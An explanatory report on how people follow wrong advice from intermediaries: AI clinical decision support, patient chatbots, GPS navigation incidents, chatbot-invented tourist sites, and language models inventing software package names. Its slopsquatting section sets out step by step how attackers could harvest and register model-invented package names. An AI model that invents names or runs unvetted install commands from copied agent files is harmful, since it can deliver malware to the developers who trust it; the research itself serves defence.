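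More experienced clinicians generally resist wrong advice better, as the mammogram and aneurysm studies both found. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a later analysis of the pathology experiment, participants relied less on the AI if they had more professional experience or had been more confident when working alone. Participants who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so a clinician's confidence in an aided decision doesn't show that they judged it independently.

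The protection that experience gives varies widely. Dratsch's most experienced radiologists graded fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, whereas Kim's most experienced radiologists barely reacted to false marks. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a study of skin disease in which members of the public deferred to AI but primary care providers were, on the whole, not misled by it. Kim had only three radiologists at each level of experience, and the studies used different tasks, so none of these results should be treated as typical of experts.

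Experienced clinicians also reject good advice more often. In the ear study, otology professors accepted the AI's recommendation in 65.8 percent of the cases where it differed from their own diagnosis, compared with 84.0 percent for senior residents and 79.7 percent for junior ones. When the professors rejected a recommendation, their final diagnosis was correct only 42.3 percent of the time. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports that, among doctors examining the esophagus for early cancer, experts were more likely than non-experts to change a correct initial decision to a wrong one even though the AI's suggestion was right. Some of the experts' apparent independence may therefore be a general reluctance to agree with the software.

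Rosbach and colleagues tested time pressure by limiting participants to ten seconds per image for half of the images. The AI led participants to overturn 19 correct judgments with the time limit and 19 without it. But the resulting estimates missed the true percentage by an average of 27.8 points with the limit, compared with 19.4 without it. Across all the images, participants also moved further towards the AI's estimates when they were rushed. With only 38 reversals in total, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of time pressure on how often they occurred. A ten-second countdown is also a poor substitute for the pressure pathologists face at work, which comes from the number of samples waiting.

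The evidence on case difficulty is thinner. Lyell's complex scenarios had eight medicines instead of three and nearly three times as many facts to consider, but the students did not follow wrong alerts significantly more often in them, probably because they weren't much harder. Without alerts, students missed the dangerous medicine in 45.8 percent of the simple scenarios and 48.3 percent of the complex ones. Interrupting the students with a dose calculation made no significant difference either, although the screen still showed them where they had left off. Lyell and colleagues also cite an experiment in which difficult cases lowered general practitioners' unaided accuracy but did not make them follow wrong advice more often.

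How hard the advice is to check may matter more than how complicated the case is. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, users are more likely to defer to an algorithm when its output is harder to corroborate. A patient with a complicated condition but an easily checked drug dose could therefore be safer than one with a simple condition whose scan only a specialist can read.

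### When assistance improves decisions

Software can catch some of the many mistakes clinicians make on their own. In the ear study, doctors made 1,300 diagnoses and corrected 384 initial errors after seeing the AI's recommendation, about eight for every correct diagnosis they abandoned. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, radiologists interpreted written findings from brain MRI scans with and without the language model DeepSeek-R1. They changed 128 of 500 diagnoses, 104 for the better and 24 for the worse.

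The aneurysm software also helped the radiologists it misled most. Working alone, the least experienced of them found 69 percent of the aneurysms, and with the software they found all of them. The share of aneurysm-free patients they correctly cleared fell from 81 to 66 percent, though this drop was not statistically significant. Many clinicians would accept that trade, since a missed aneurysm can kill and a false alarm usually leads to another scan. But follow-up can be invasive and cause complications. Most people who have a brain scan do not have an aneurysm, so in ordinary practice false alarms could outnumber real findings by far more than they did in this experiment, where the researchers selected the scans.

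Access to a good model doesn't guarantee better decisions. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, reports a late 2023 trial of 50 US physicians that compared those who had a language model with those who had only conventional resources. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, an adjusted difference of two points with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. The model alone scored 16 points higher on these cases than the physicians without it, so wrong advice can hardly have been the main reason that access helped so little.

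Later trials have had better results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. They still did not outperform the AI alone. The paper also describes a second trial by Goh and colleagues, on decisions about managing patients, in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer.

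These results suggest that a clinician is a useful safeguard against the software only if they reject its advice mainly when it is wrong. When the software is usually right, a clinician who overrules it freely will introduce more errors than they prevent. In the ear study, when a recommendation differed from their own diagnosis, doctors were right in 95.9 percent of the cases where they accepted it and 31.7 percent of those where they rejected it.

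### When the patient consults the model directly

Patients who consult a language model themselves must decide what to tell it, and they have no clinician to catch its mistakes. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in written scenarios, such as a student who suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name the conditions they were considering and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

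Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2 percent. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

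The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of conversations, depending on the model, well below their rate when given the full scenario. Much of the remaining error came afterwards, when people left the relevant condition out of their final answer.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts closely and found problems on both sides:

- In 16 of the 30, the user's first message left out important information. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later.
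- In two, the model began with a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the user supplied more details. In two others, it fixed on a minor term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia".
- Across the wider set of conversations, two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The advice to lie down is plainly the intermediary's error, because a nearly identical request got the right answer. An incomplete description is closer to the user's own error, but people without medical training often don't know which symptoms matter, and a doctor would ask about them. A model that answers without asking shares some of the responsibility.

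Errors are harder to attribute when users failed to pick up a correct suggestion. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 percent were correct. The users' final lists were 38.7 percent correct, only slightly better than the models' suggestions. The users failed to pick out the right condition, but the models had listed it among wrong ones. Some errors began with the model, some with the user's description and some in the exchange between them, and 30 transcripts are too few to estimate the proportions.

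Bean and colleagues collected these conversations between August and October 2024. Newer models would probably do better when given the full scenario, but their users might not improve by the same amount. When the researchers replaced the human participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than real people did. A developer who tested a medical assistant only on simulated patients would therefore have overestimated how well it would work with real people.

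### From vignettes to clinics

An experiment with planted errors can show that wrong advice changes decisions. Qazi and colleagues randomly chose which physicians received the errors, so differences in skill are unlikely to explain the difference between the groups. A hospital could not ethically run the same experiment on its patients.

It is much harder to estimate the number of injured patients from such an experiment. Qazi's physicians could encounter errors in half of their cases, and Dratsch's radiologists encountered them in 30 percent of the mammograms that followed the first ten. A system that failed this often in practice might quickly lose its users' confidence. A more reliable system would give fewer wrong answers, but clinicians might be less prepared for each one. These effects would change the number of injuries in opposite directions, and the experiments do not show which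 is larger.

Planted errors can also fall on different cases from natural ones. A researcher can attach a wrong diagnosis to a case that most doctors would get right. If real systems tend to fail on cases that doctors also find difficult, their wrong advice will have fewer correct judgments to overturn. Planted errors may be a reasonable model of the danger if real systems fail on cases that doctors find easy.

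Vignettes also leave out much of ordinary care. Participants can't examine the patient, order a test and wait for the result, or see the patient get worse and reconsider. In practice, a pharmacist or a second radiologist might catch the error. But tired clinicians with a full waiting room may check less than volunteers in a study. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomized trials have used static text or structured tasks, not consultations in which the doctor is still gathering information.

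Some evidence from real patients comes from software that hospitals have long used to interpret electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of recordings that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in about a quarter of cases, and 10 percent led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. The figures do not show how many of the clinicians would have misread the recordings without the software.

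*Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection* describes an emergency department that used fracture-detection software on alternate days. Doctors had to revise the diagnosis the next day in 35 of 405 examinations without the software (8.6 percent) and 15 of 262 with it (5.7 percent). Eight of the revisions without the software and one of those with it changed the child's treatment. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the software may have had little effect, but there is no sign here that its mistakes outweighed its help. The totals do not separate errors the software caused from errors it failed to prevent, so in some of the 15 cases the doctor might have made the right diagnosis without it.

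## Wrong directions from navigation systems

When a navigation system gives wrong directions, it is usually easier to tell where the error began than when a patient and a language model misunderstand each other. A driver enters little more than a destination, and it is often clear whether it was the right one.

*Zahlen, bitte! 52 "Deaths caused by GPS"* (Borchers) mentions a couple on their way to Denmark who mistyped Puttgarden, on the German island of Fehmarn, and drove to Puttgarten on the island of Rügen. The device had taken them to the place they entered. *Understanding "Death by GPS"* (Lin, Kuehl and colleagues, 2017) describes a British couple and their children who were stranded for four days in Australia on an unsealed road that torrential rain had turned to mud. They had followed their device because they thought it was suggesting a shortcut, and nothing in the account indicates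 that they had entered the wrong destination.

The couple bound for Denmark knew their destination, so a glance at the map could have revealed the error. People don't always check the map. Lin and colleagues also mention a driver in Belgium who set out for a nearby train station and ended up in Croatia. But knowing the destination didn't help the family in Australia, who may well have been heading towards it. They needed to know the condition of the road and were relying on the device for that.

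### What 158 news reports contain

Lin and colleagues contacted police departments and US safety agencies and learned that nobody kept a database of serious incidents involving navigation devices, so they used news reports, a method borrowed from public health. They searched the LexisNexis archive for English-language stories published since 2010, refining their keywords along the way, and found 408 relevant articles. Removing opinion columns and duplicate accounts left 158 reports, each describing a different incident.

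Two members of the team, both trained in geography and computer science, coded what had happened, how serious it was and how the technology had contributed. They developed the categories on ten reports, then tested them on 40 that both coded. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when coders agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.69 to 0.95, and was 0.79 for technological causes. This is good agreement, but it doesn't show that the reports were accurate.

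Crashes accounted for 90 of the 158 incidents, and 51 of the crashes involved a single vehicle. In 31 other incidents people got stuck or stranded, in 25 they made a long detour, in seven they drove on the wrong side of the road, and in five they trespassed. Fifty-two people died, in 44 of the incidents.

Single-vehicle collisions made up 57 percent of these crashes, compared with 15 percent in a representative sample of US crashes. Collisions with buildings, walls, guardrails and low bridges made up 42 percent, compared with less than 2 percent in the US sample. Navigation devices may well cause unusual kinds of crash, but news outlets are also more likely to report a truck stuck under a bridge than a dented bumper.

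The reports contained enough information for the coders to assign a technological cause to 120 incidents:

| Technological cause | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Missing or incorrect information about a road | 64 |
| Poor spoken or visual instructions | 18 |
| Unsuitable or poorly explained route preference | 18 |
| Selection of a similar but wrong destination | 8 |
| Right place name linked to the wrong location | 7 |
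| Missing or incorrect roads or other objects on the map | 5 |

Of the 158 incidents, 120 had a known cause. Missing or incorrect road information contributed to 64 of those 120 (53 percent), and problems with instructions and with route preferences contributed to about 15 percent each. The 64 incidents include 30 that involved physical characteristics such as the road's width or surface, and 17 that involved the clearance under a bridge. Lin and colleagues' best-known finding, that missing road characteristics contributed to more than 24 percent of incidents, refers to those 30 as a share of the 120.

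The typical map error was to show a real road but omit a fact about it that mattered to the driver. Lin and colleagues suspect that map companies add roads faster than they add the information needed to route people along them safely.

The coders were looking for technological causes, not for who introduced the error, so we can't fully separate drivers' errors from devices' errors in the table. Skiers bound for La Plagne in the Alps arrived in a town called Plagne, 715 kilometers away. They may have entered the wrong name, or the device may have picked the wrong place from a correct one. A truck driver who hits a low bridge received a bad route, but may never have entered the truck's height. In Nevada, a Canadian couple chose the "shortest path" option, but the device didn't warn them that the shortest route could be dangerous. It took them onto a little-maintained road. They were stranded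 for 49 days, and the husband died.

Instructions can also be correct but easy to misread. One driver came at night to a freeway ramp right beside a railroad track. The device instructed him to turn right, and he turned onto the track. Ten kilometers later a train destroyed his car, though he jumped out in time.

Navigation devices compensate for imprecise satellite positions by moving the car's marker to the nearest road on the map. Lin and colleagues think this probably happened in three incidents in which people drove along railroad tracks, and in a few in which they drove on the wrong side of a divided road. If so, drivers who checked the screen would have seen their car on the correct road, which may have made the error harder to notice.

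### Unfamiliar places and distraction

Of the incidents in which the coders could tell whether the driver was local, 78 percent involved non-local drivers. One woman who drove into a swamp said she didn't know the area and assumed the road was okay. Lin and colleagues conclude that non-local drivers are at substantially greater risk, which is plausible because they know less about the roads, but the figure doesn't establish it. People probably use navigation devices much more when they are away from home, so most incidents could involve non-local drivers even if locals faced the same risk per trip. The coders also couldn't classify 37 percent of the drivers.

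Distraction was significantly associated with more serious incidents and played a part in 21 of the 44 fatal ones. In five of those 21, the driver was using a feature that wasn't essential for navigation. One driver killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map. A device can distract a driver even when its directions are correct, so a large share of the "deaths by GPS" may have had nothing to do with wrong directions.

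Differences in reporting may also explain part of the link between distraction and death. Police probably investigate fatal crashes more thoroughly than minor ones, so they are more likely to find out what the driver was doing.

### Why the reports cannot give an accident rate

Researchers can't calculate from the news reports how often navigation devices lead to accidents, because the reports give neither the number of accidents nor the number of trips on which people used a device. Journalists tend to favor fatal or unusual events, and 97 percent of the articles came from five English-speaking countries. Some accidents are missing because the driver died alone and nobody knew that a device had played a part. Some reports may exaggerate the device's role, because drivers have a motive to blame it. One man blamed his device after police caught him driving the wrong way along an Australian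 highway for more than ten kilometers.

An accident rate would still leave out the accidents that navigation devices prevent. Lin and colleagues think the devices have probably saved many lives by guiding people to emergency services and keeping them from getting lost, and Borchers also credits satellite navigation with saving many lives. Neither gives figures. Their argument is still strong, because drivers without a device also take wrong turns and can be just as distracted by a paper map. Most paper maps don't show whether rain has made a dirt road impassable either.

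A fair test would compare errors and injuries on similar trips with and without a navigation device. The 158 reports are useful for finding out how directions go wrong, but they include no such comparison, so they are no reason to think that people would be safer without a device.

### The bridge over Snow Creek

On the night of September 30, 2022, Philip Paxson was driving home from his daughter's ninth birthday party in Hickory, North Carolina. His Jeep went off the edge of a collapsed bridge and fell about 20 feet into Snow Creek, where he drowned. The bridge had partly collapsed in 2013 and nobody had repaired it. Schoenbaum (2023) reported in *A man allegedly drove off a collapsed bridge* that Paxson's family sued Google and several property companies for negligence in September 2023.

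Some important facts come from the state's Highway Patrol rather than the lawsuit. Troopers found no barriers or warning signs at the bridge. According to the news site Mahoning Matters, the patrol said barricades normally blocked the road, but that someone had removed them after vandals damaged them. Neither state nor local officials maintained the bridge, and the company that developed the area had dissolved.

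The account of Google's role in the accident comes mainly from the family, who allege that Paxson was following Google Maps, that it directed him over the bridge, and that several people had already told Google about the collapse. Emails in the court filing give the last claim some support. They concern a Hickory resident who used the app's "suggest an edit" feature in September 2020 to report that it was sending drivers over the bridge. In November 2020, Google confirmed that it had received her report and was reviewing it. The family alleges that Google then did nothing.

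If the emails are genuine, Google received a correction just over two years before Paxson died. The emails don't show whether an employee ever read it, or why the map stayed the same. Schoenbaum reported that when the family sued, a Google spokesperson expressed sympathy and said the company was reviewing the lawsuit. No court had yet tested the allegations or decided who was legally responsible.

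If the family is right about the route, this was an intermediary's error, since Paxson had asked for directions home. He lived only about ten minutes away, but he didn't know the neighborhood, and it was dark and raining. Classifying drivers as local or non-local could easily have put him in the wrong group.

Residents were best placed to notice the error because they already knew about the bridge, but that also meant they didn't need directions. A way of reporting errors can pass their knowledge on to visitors, who need directions because they lack it, but only if somebody acts on the reports.

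### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

Trained navigators can also follow a wrong position when they have good evidence against it. On June 10, 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground about ten miles east of Nantucket Island. It was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The following account comes from the official US investigation, the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). (The NTSB is the National Transportation Safety Board.)

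About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. Without a satellite signal, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading. The estimate didn't account for wind or current. The receiver signaled the change with a one-second chirp and the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen. The officers knew what the letters meant, but all testified that they hadn't seen them. The autopilot continued to use the receiver's positions as though they came from satellites, while the wind and sea slowly pushed the ship off course.

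Nobody noticed for more than 34 hours, even though the officers had several apparent safeguards:

- They plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour. But they took each position from the GPS receiver, so the chart necessarily agreed with it.
- An alarm was supposed to sound if the GPS position differed from the autopilot's own estimate by more than 200 meters. Once the receiver had switched to dead reckoning, both estimates used the same speed and heading data, so they agreed with each other and were both wrong.
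- A depth alarm could have warned them that the water was too shallow. Someone had left it on the setting for use in port, which made it useless at sea.
- The ship had a second navigation system, Loran-C, which used radio signals from land and indicated the correct position when the ship ran aground. The chief officer and the navigator said they had compared it with the GPS from time to time, but the NTSB concluded that no deliberate cross-checking took place. The second officer regarded it as a backup in case the GPS failed.

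The last item was the only working independent check on the ship's position. The others either repeated the receiver's error or were effectively switched off.

The officers also misread or ignored signs that the ship was off course. The chief officer expected to pass a buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and an object appeared on the radar at about the right time and place. He took it for the buoy, although he couldn't see it in the glare of the setting sun. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles to the west. During the next watch, lookouts reported red lights that ships in the traffic lanes don't normally see. The second officer acknowledged the report and did nothing. He never saw the next buoy, but told the captain that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track. A lookout later reported blue and white water straight ahead, and the second officer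 again did nothing.

Skitka's experiments suggested that students followed a wrong computer mainly because they failed to look at other instruments. That fits the officers' failure to read the letters on the GPS screen, but not the second officer's later behavior, since the lookouts told him directly about things that should not have been there. He seems to have given their reports too little weight, perhaps because the GPS had worked well for three and a half years, while an unfamiliar light can have many causes.

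The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, but also their training, the design of the equipment and the procedures for using it. A single accident, investigated because the ship ran aground, can't show how often officers notice a failing receiver and correct their course in time.

### Places and routes from chatbots

Navigation systems direct people to a destination they have chosen, but chatbots can also choose the destination. According to the AI Incident Database (2026), a trek operator in Peru intervened in September 2025 when he saw an apparently AI-generated itinerary for tourists looking for the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay", which does not exist. Slashdot's *What Happens When AI Directs Tourists to Places That Don't Exist?*, which summarizes a BBC report, says the two tourists were determined to hike there alone. High altitude and patchy phone coverage could have made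 that dangerous.

Tourists in Tasmania went looking for the Weldborough Hot Springs after a tour company recommended them on its website. Weldborough is a real town, but it has never had hot springs (Euronews, 2026). Ralphs's *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs* traces the recommendation to an AI-generated blog post. The tourists may therefore never have used a chatbot themselves, and they had no obvious reason to suspect that AI was involved.

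A driver's navigation system might reveal that a place is invented. It has to match a destination to a location before it can calculate a route, so a search for a canyon that doesn't exist may return nothing. But this check fails if the invented attraction is supposed to be in a real town. Someone who asks for directions to Weldborough will get correct ones, because the town exists and the error happened before the request.

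Other chatbot errors are much more like ordinary map errors. The OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation Leads Tourists to Nonexistent Festival in Romania* (2026) describes thousands of people who traveled to the village of Jurilovca after ChatGPT and other systems wrongly confirmed that a festival was taking place that year. If it had taken place in earlier years, the systems may have been repeating outdated information, like a map that still shows a fallen bridge.

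Chatbots can also recommend real routes that are unsuitable for the person asking. The OECD's *AI Route Guidance Leads Tourists into Danger in Polish Tatra Mountains* (2026) describes two Lithuanian tourists who followed AI-generated advice into climbing terrain and needed a helicopter rescue. The OECD's *AI Hiking Recommendation Leads to Rescue of Unprepared Hiker in Zhejiang* (2026) describes a man in China who was injured and trapped on a route that a chatbot had recommended without warning him about its difficulty or the equipment he needed. These summaries are AI-generated, so their details deserve some caution.

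In both rescues, the mountains existed, but the traveler lacked information about the terrain. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern on roads, where missing facts about real roads contributed to far more incidents than missing or wrongly mapped roads did. Invented places attract more attention, but the rescues in these few cases were from real ones.

A wrong road on a shared map stays there, so a resident can find it and report it. A chatbot may describe a route differently to the next person who asks, and people who know the area may never see the answer.

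## Invented package names, web addresses and phone numbers used by attackers

Nobody was trying to profit from the wrong directions that sent drivers onto railroad tracks. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *Package Hallucinations*, ask readers to imagine a navigation system that sends a tired driver to an empty field, where someone is waiting because they know the system sometimes makes this mistake. Because a stranger predicted the mistake, it is far more dangerous, even though the directions are no more wrong.

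To exploit an intermediary's error in this way, an attacker has to learn of it in advance and gain control of whatever it points to. Invented package names and web addresses suit attackers because the first person to register one usually gets it. With phone numbers, fraudsters instead start with a number they already control and get a search engine or chatbot to present it as somebody else's.

### Typosquatting and slopsquatting step by step

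| | Typosquatting | Slopsquatting |
|---|---|---|
| Where the wrong name comes from | A developer mistypes a real name | A language model invents a name in answer to a proper request |
| How the attacker finds it | Lists likely misspellings of popular packages | Asks the model coding questions and looks up its suggestions in the registry |
| What the attacker does | Publishes malware under the misspelled name | Publishes malware under the invented name |
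| How the victim gets the malware | Makes the same typing error | Asks a similar question, gets the same name and installs it |
| What the victim would have to notice | The name differs from the one they meant to type | The name matches the advice, but the package is malicious |

Slopsquatting takes little skill or access. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who uses the same language models as everyone else and cannot alter them. Churilov adopts the same threat model and estimates that collecting nearly 200,000 answers cost about $1,160 in model fees. Publishing a package is free. A typosquatter doesn't need a model, since anyone can work out likely misspellings by dropping, doubling or swapping letters.

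A developer who knows the right package name can spot a typo by comparing it with what was typed, but an invented name will match the assistant's answer exactly. To catch it, the developer would have to judge the package itself, for example by checking who published it and when. Spracklen and colleagues point out that an attacker can write convincing documentation and set up a code repository that looks like a real project's, so even a careful developer may be misled.

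A quick web search could also give false reassurance. Almost 9 percent of the invented Python names that Spracklen and colleagues collected belonged to real JavaScript packages. A developer who searched for one of these names might find the JavaScript package and assume it was the Python one.

Most invented package names differ from real ones by more than a typo. Spracklen and colleagues counted the single-character insertions, deletions or substitutions needed to turn each invented Python name into the nearest real one. Only 13.4 percent needed one or two edits, and nearly half needed at least six. A tool that looks for misspellings of real packages would therefore miss most invented names, as would an attacker who only listed misspellings.

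The names that several models invent may be an exception. Churilov found 104 names that all five models in the 2026 study invented, and 54 of these were one edit away from a registered package. Some of that closeness is probably chance, because the registries now hold so many names. Churilov stopped using a two-edit measure because 81 of the 104 names were that close to a registered package. A typosquatter and a slopsquatter could sometimes choose the same name. When a malicious package appears under such a name, the registration alone doesn't show whether the attacker hoped to exploit a user's typo or a model's invention.

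### How often models invent packages

The 2024 study by Spracklen and colleagues is the usual baseline. They gave 16 models coding prompts and collected 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples. Half the prompts were popular questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages.

Working out which packages a piece of code needs is difficult, so the researchers collected names in three ways. They read any install commands in the model's answer, asked the model which packages its code required, and asked it which packages would help with the original task. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from a January 10, 2024 list of the registry's packages.

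The models named packages 2.23 million times, and 19.7 percent of those mentions were invented. In total, the models invented 205,474 different names. On average, the invented share was 5.2 percent for the commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, and 21.7 percent for the open-source ones.

These percentages aren't the share of install commands that were wrong. Only about 7 percent of the answers contained an install command, so most of the names must have come from the follow-up questions. A developer whose code failed to run might well ask the same questions, but many developers would never see those names.

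Whether a model will repeat an invented name matters more to an attacker than how often it invents names. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package name and ran each one ten more times. The same name reappeared in all ten runs for 43 percent of the prompts and in none for 39 percent. Most of the remaining names reappeared more than once.

So an attacker can ask a question several times and register only the names that recur. But the researchers repeated the prompts exactly, and real users will word their questions differently, so the 43 percent is not the chance that the next developer with a similar problem will receive the same name.

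Making a language model's output less random doesn't stop it from inventing package names. Models usually choose each piece of text partly at random, but a setting called greedy decoding makes them take the most likely option every time. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that eight models invented 24.7 percent of Python packages in ordinary use and 19.3 percent with greedy decoding. The rate with greedy decoding did not vary between repeated runs, which helps an attacker who asks the same question as a victim.

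Churilov repeated the 2024 study with the same prompts and five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. The answers date from April 2026. The fourth version of the paper, published in November 2026, corrects the earlier ones by checking the names against the live registries. Churilov counted a name as absent only if two different methods agreed in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name also counted as invented if the package appeared only after the model had suggested it. These checks, together with the removal of correct import names, lowered every model's rate of invented names by about a fifth.

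After correction, invented names made up 3.6 to 5.0 percent of the five models' package mentions, and 2.2 to 3.4 percent of all answers contained at least one. DeepSeek V3.2, the only one of the five with downloadable weights, had a rate of 4.8 percent, so the large gap between commercial and open models had disappeared in this group. But the best model did no better than GPT-4 Turbo, the best in 2024, which also invented 3.6 percent.

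The two studies are not perfectly comparable. Churilov took names from install commands and import statements, and did not ask the models to list packages afterwards. The prompts had also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, which would make their rates look better. Churilov tested the models without tools for looking up packages, so a coding agent that searches the registry might do better.

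Smaller models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses* tested eight models, some of them very small, and one with about 1.5 billion parameters invented nearly half of the packages it named. The results also depend on the method of counting. Treating modules built into Python as missing packages raised the average rate of invented packages from 24.7 to 32.3 percent.

### Names that several models share

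In 2024, 81 percent of the distinct invented names were each invented by only one of the 16 models. An attacker who studied one model would have learned little about most of the names that another would invent. The 104 names that all five of Churilov's models invented are especially useful to an attacker, because registering one of them can reach the customers of several companies.

These names make up less than 5 percent of the 2,282 distinct names in the 2026 study, but by Churilov's counts they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or about 42 percent. A few commonly invented names may therefore produce much of the danger, even when a model also invents many rare ones.

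Churilov suggests that shared training data may explain some of the overlap. If many online tutorials refer to a package by an informal name, models from different companies may learn the same wrong name. They may also apply the same naming convention too widely. Either way, if one company fixed its own model, the other companies' models would still give the wrong name.

An attacker can't register all of these names. Four belong to npm scopes, which are prefixes reserved for a particular organization. PyPI also blocks some names. Its security team told Churilov that 41 names on an earlier, longer version of the list were open to registration, but did not specify which. Churilov has not estimated how many of the current Python names are open, so 104 is an upper limit on how many names an outsider could claim.

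### Registrations and actual attacks

The invention rates measure only the opportunity for an attack. Churilov also checked how often somebody had taken it.

Of the 2,282 invented names, people had registered 25 by November 7, 2026, about six months after the models produced them. That is roughly 1 percent. The 25 registrations were:

- 22 published packages whose contents Churilov did not inspect
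- one package that npm had removed as malware
- one empty package whose publisher described it as a reservation
- one package that contained no code

The confirmed malicious share is thus one name in 2,282. If all 22 uninspected packages were malicious too, it would be about 1 percent. The true share is probably much lower, because honest developers also look for short, descriptive names that nobody has taken, and security researchers reserve names to protect them. The study had no comparison group of equally plausible names that models had not invented, so it can't show whether a name was more likely to be registered because a model had invented it. It could also have missed packages published and deleted between April and November, unless they left a malware record.

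Churilov meant to share the list of names common to all five models only with PyPI's security team and the security company Socket, but it was online by mistake from April 30 to November 7, 2026. This allowed Churilov to test whether publishing invented names attracts attackers. In the main comparison, people registered none of 87 names on the public list and two of 101 similar names that had stayed private.

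So publication had no detectable effect. But the study was too small to rule out a modest one, since it could reliably have detected only a rise from about 1 percent to at least 10.5 percent. The list may also have had few readers. People downloaded the archive containing it 20 times, and one public copy remained online. A list that circulated among criminals might have a different effect.

Churilov also found that the models suggested at least 23 package names that had hosted malware in the past. The models had not strictly invented these names, since packages had existed under them. The malware records don't show why the attackers chose them, and some may have been typosquatting. npm had replaced the malware under 13 of the names with its own placeholder, which prevents outsiders from publishing there again. The other ten were PyPI packages that no longer exist. Churilov considers names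 with such a history natural targets because models continue to suggest them after the malware is gone.

The rate of exploitation looks far higher in *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026), but many of the packages it counts may be confusing or neglected rather than planted by attackers. Raj and Sahu tested a detector on the output of small models that people can run on their own computers. It flagged 179 package suggestions as invented, and about half of these packages were already on PyPI. Raj and Sahu describe the existing packages as "squats or low-quality lookalikes", but a classifier flagged them mainly because they listed few maintainers or had no link to a code repository. Those traits justify a closer look but don't show that a package is malware. One name, the import name of a popular image library, accounted for 36 of the 90 flags.

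There is better evidence that people install packages with invented names once someone publishes them. Spracklen and colleagues cite a test in which Lanyado, a security researcher, published a package under an invented name. People downloaded it, and it ended up in other software. The test shows that the later steps of the attack can work, but not how often criminals carry them out. None of these studies identifies a person who installed malware because a language model had invented its name.

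### How react-codeshift spread

The usual threat model leaves out that attackers can find invented package names without asking a language model. The name react-codeshift, the invented package in Eriksen's report of January 2026, was already in public instruction files for coding agents. Eriksen found it by searching the code-hosting site GitHub for commands that referred to unpublished packages, and an attacker could have done the same.

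All 237 repositories containing the name traced back to one set of files, and almost all were direct copies. About 100 copies kept the instruction in exactly the same place, one user had put it in more than 30 repositories, and somebody had translated it into Japanese. None of the repositories was a major project, but copying made the error more durable. A newer model that never invented the name would still run the command if someone gave it one of these files.

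Eriksen's evidence that agents were using the files comes from npm's download counts. A new package that nobody uses typically receives 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, from security scanners and services that copy the registry, and then none. Eriksen's placeholder received about 74 on the first day and 12 over the next five days. Download counts don't identify who downloaded a package, so a few of those 12 could have come from curious people or slow scanners.

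The files used the npx command, which runs a package and downloads it first if necessary. It asks for permission before downloading, but Eriksen expects both agents and people to approve almost automatically. The permission prompt shows little besides the package name, so users can't tell from it that the package might be malicious.

People invent package names too. Eriksen's *npx Confusion* describes a database tool whose official documentation told users to run a package that nobody had published. Eriksen followed the instructions in July 2025 and got an error. Documentation is also a trusted intermediary, and an attacker who had registered the name could have exploited the mistake in the same way.

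Eriksen's placeholder was harmless, so the case wasn't a successful attack. Eriksen works for Aikido, which sells software security tools and so benefits when people take such threats seriously.

### Invented web addresses

Code often depends on things other than packages. Li and Gao (2025), in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, gave four models from the GPT and Llama families 439,138 prompts and found that the models also invented web domains, GitHub accounts and plugins for the systems that build and test software. Most of the plugins the models recommended did not exist. An attacker could claim many of these names by opening an account or registering a domain.

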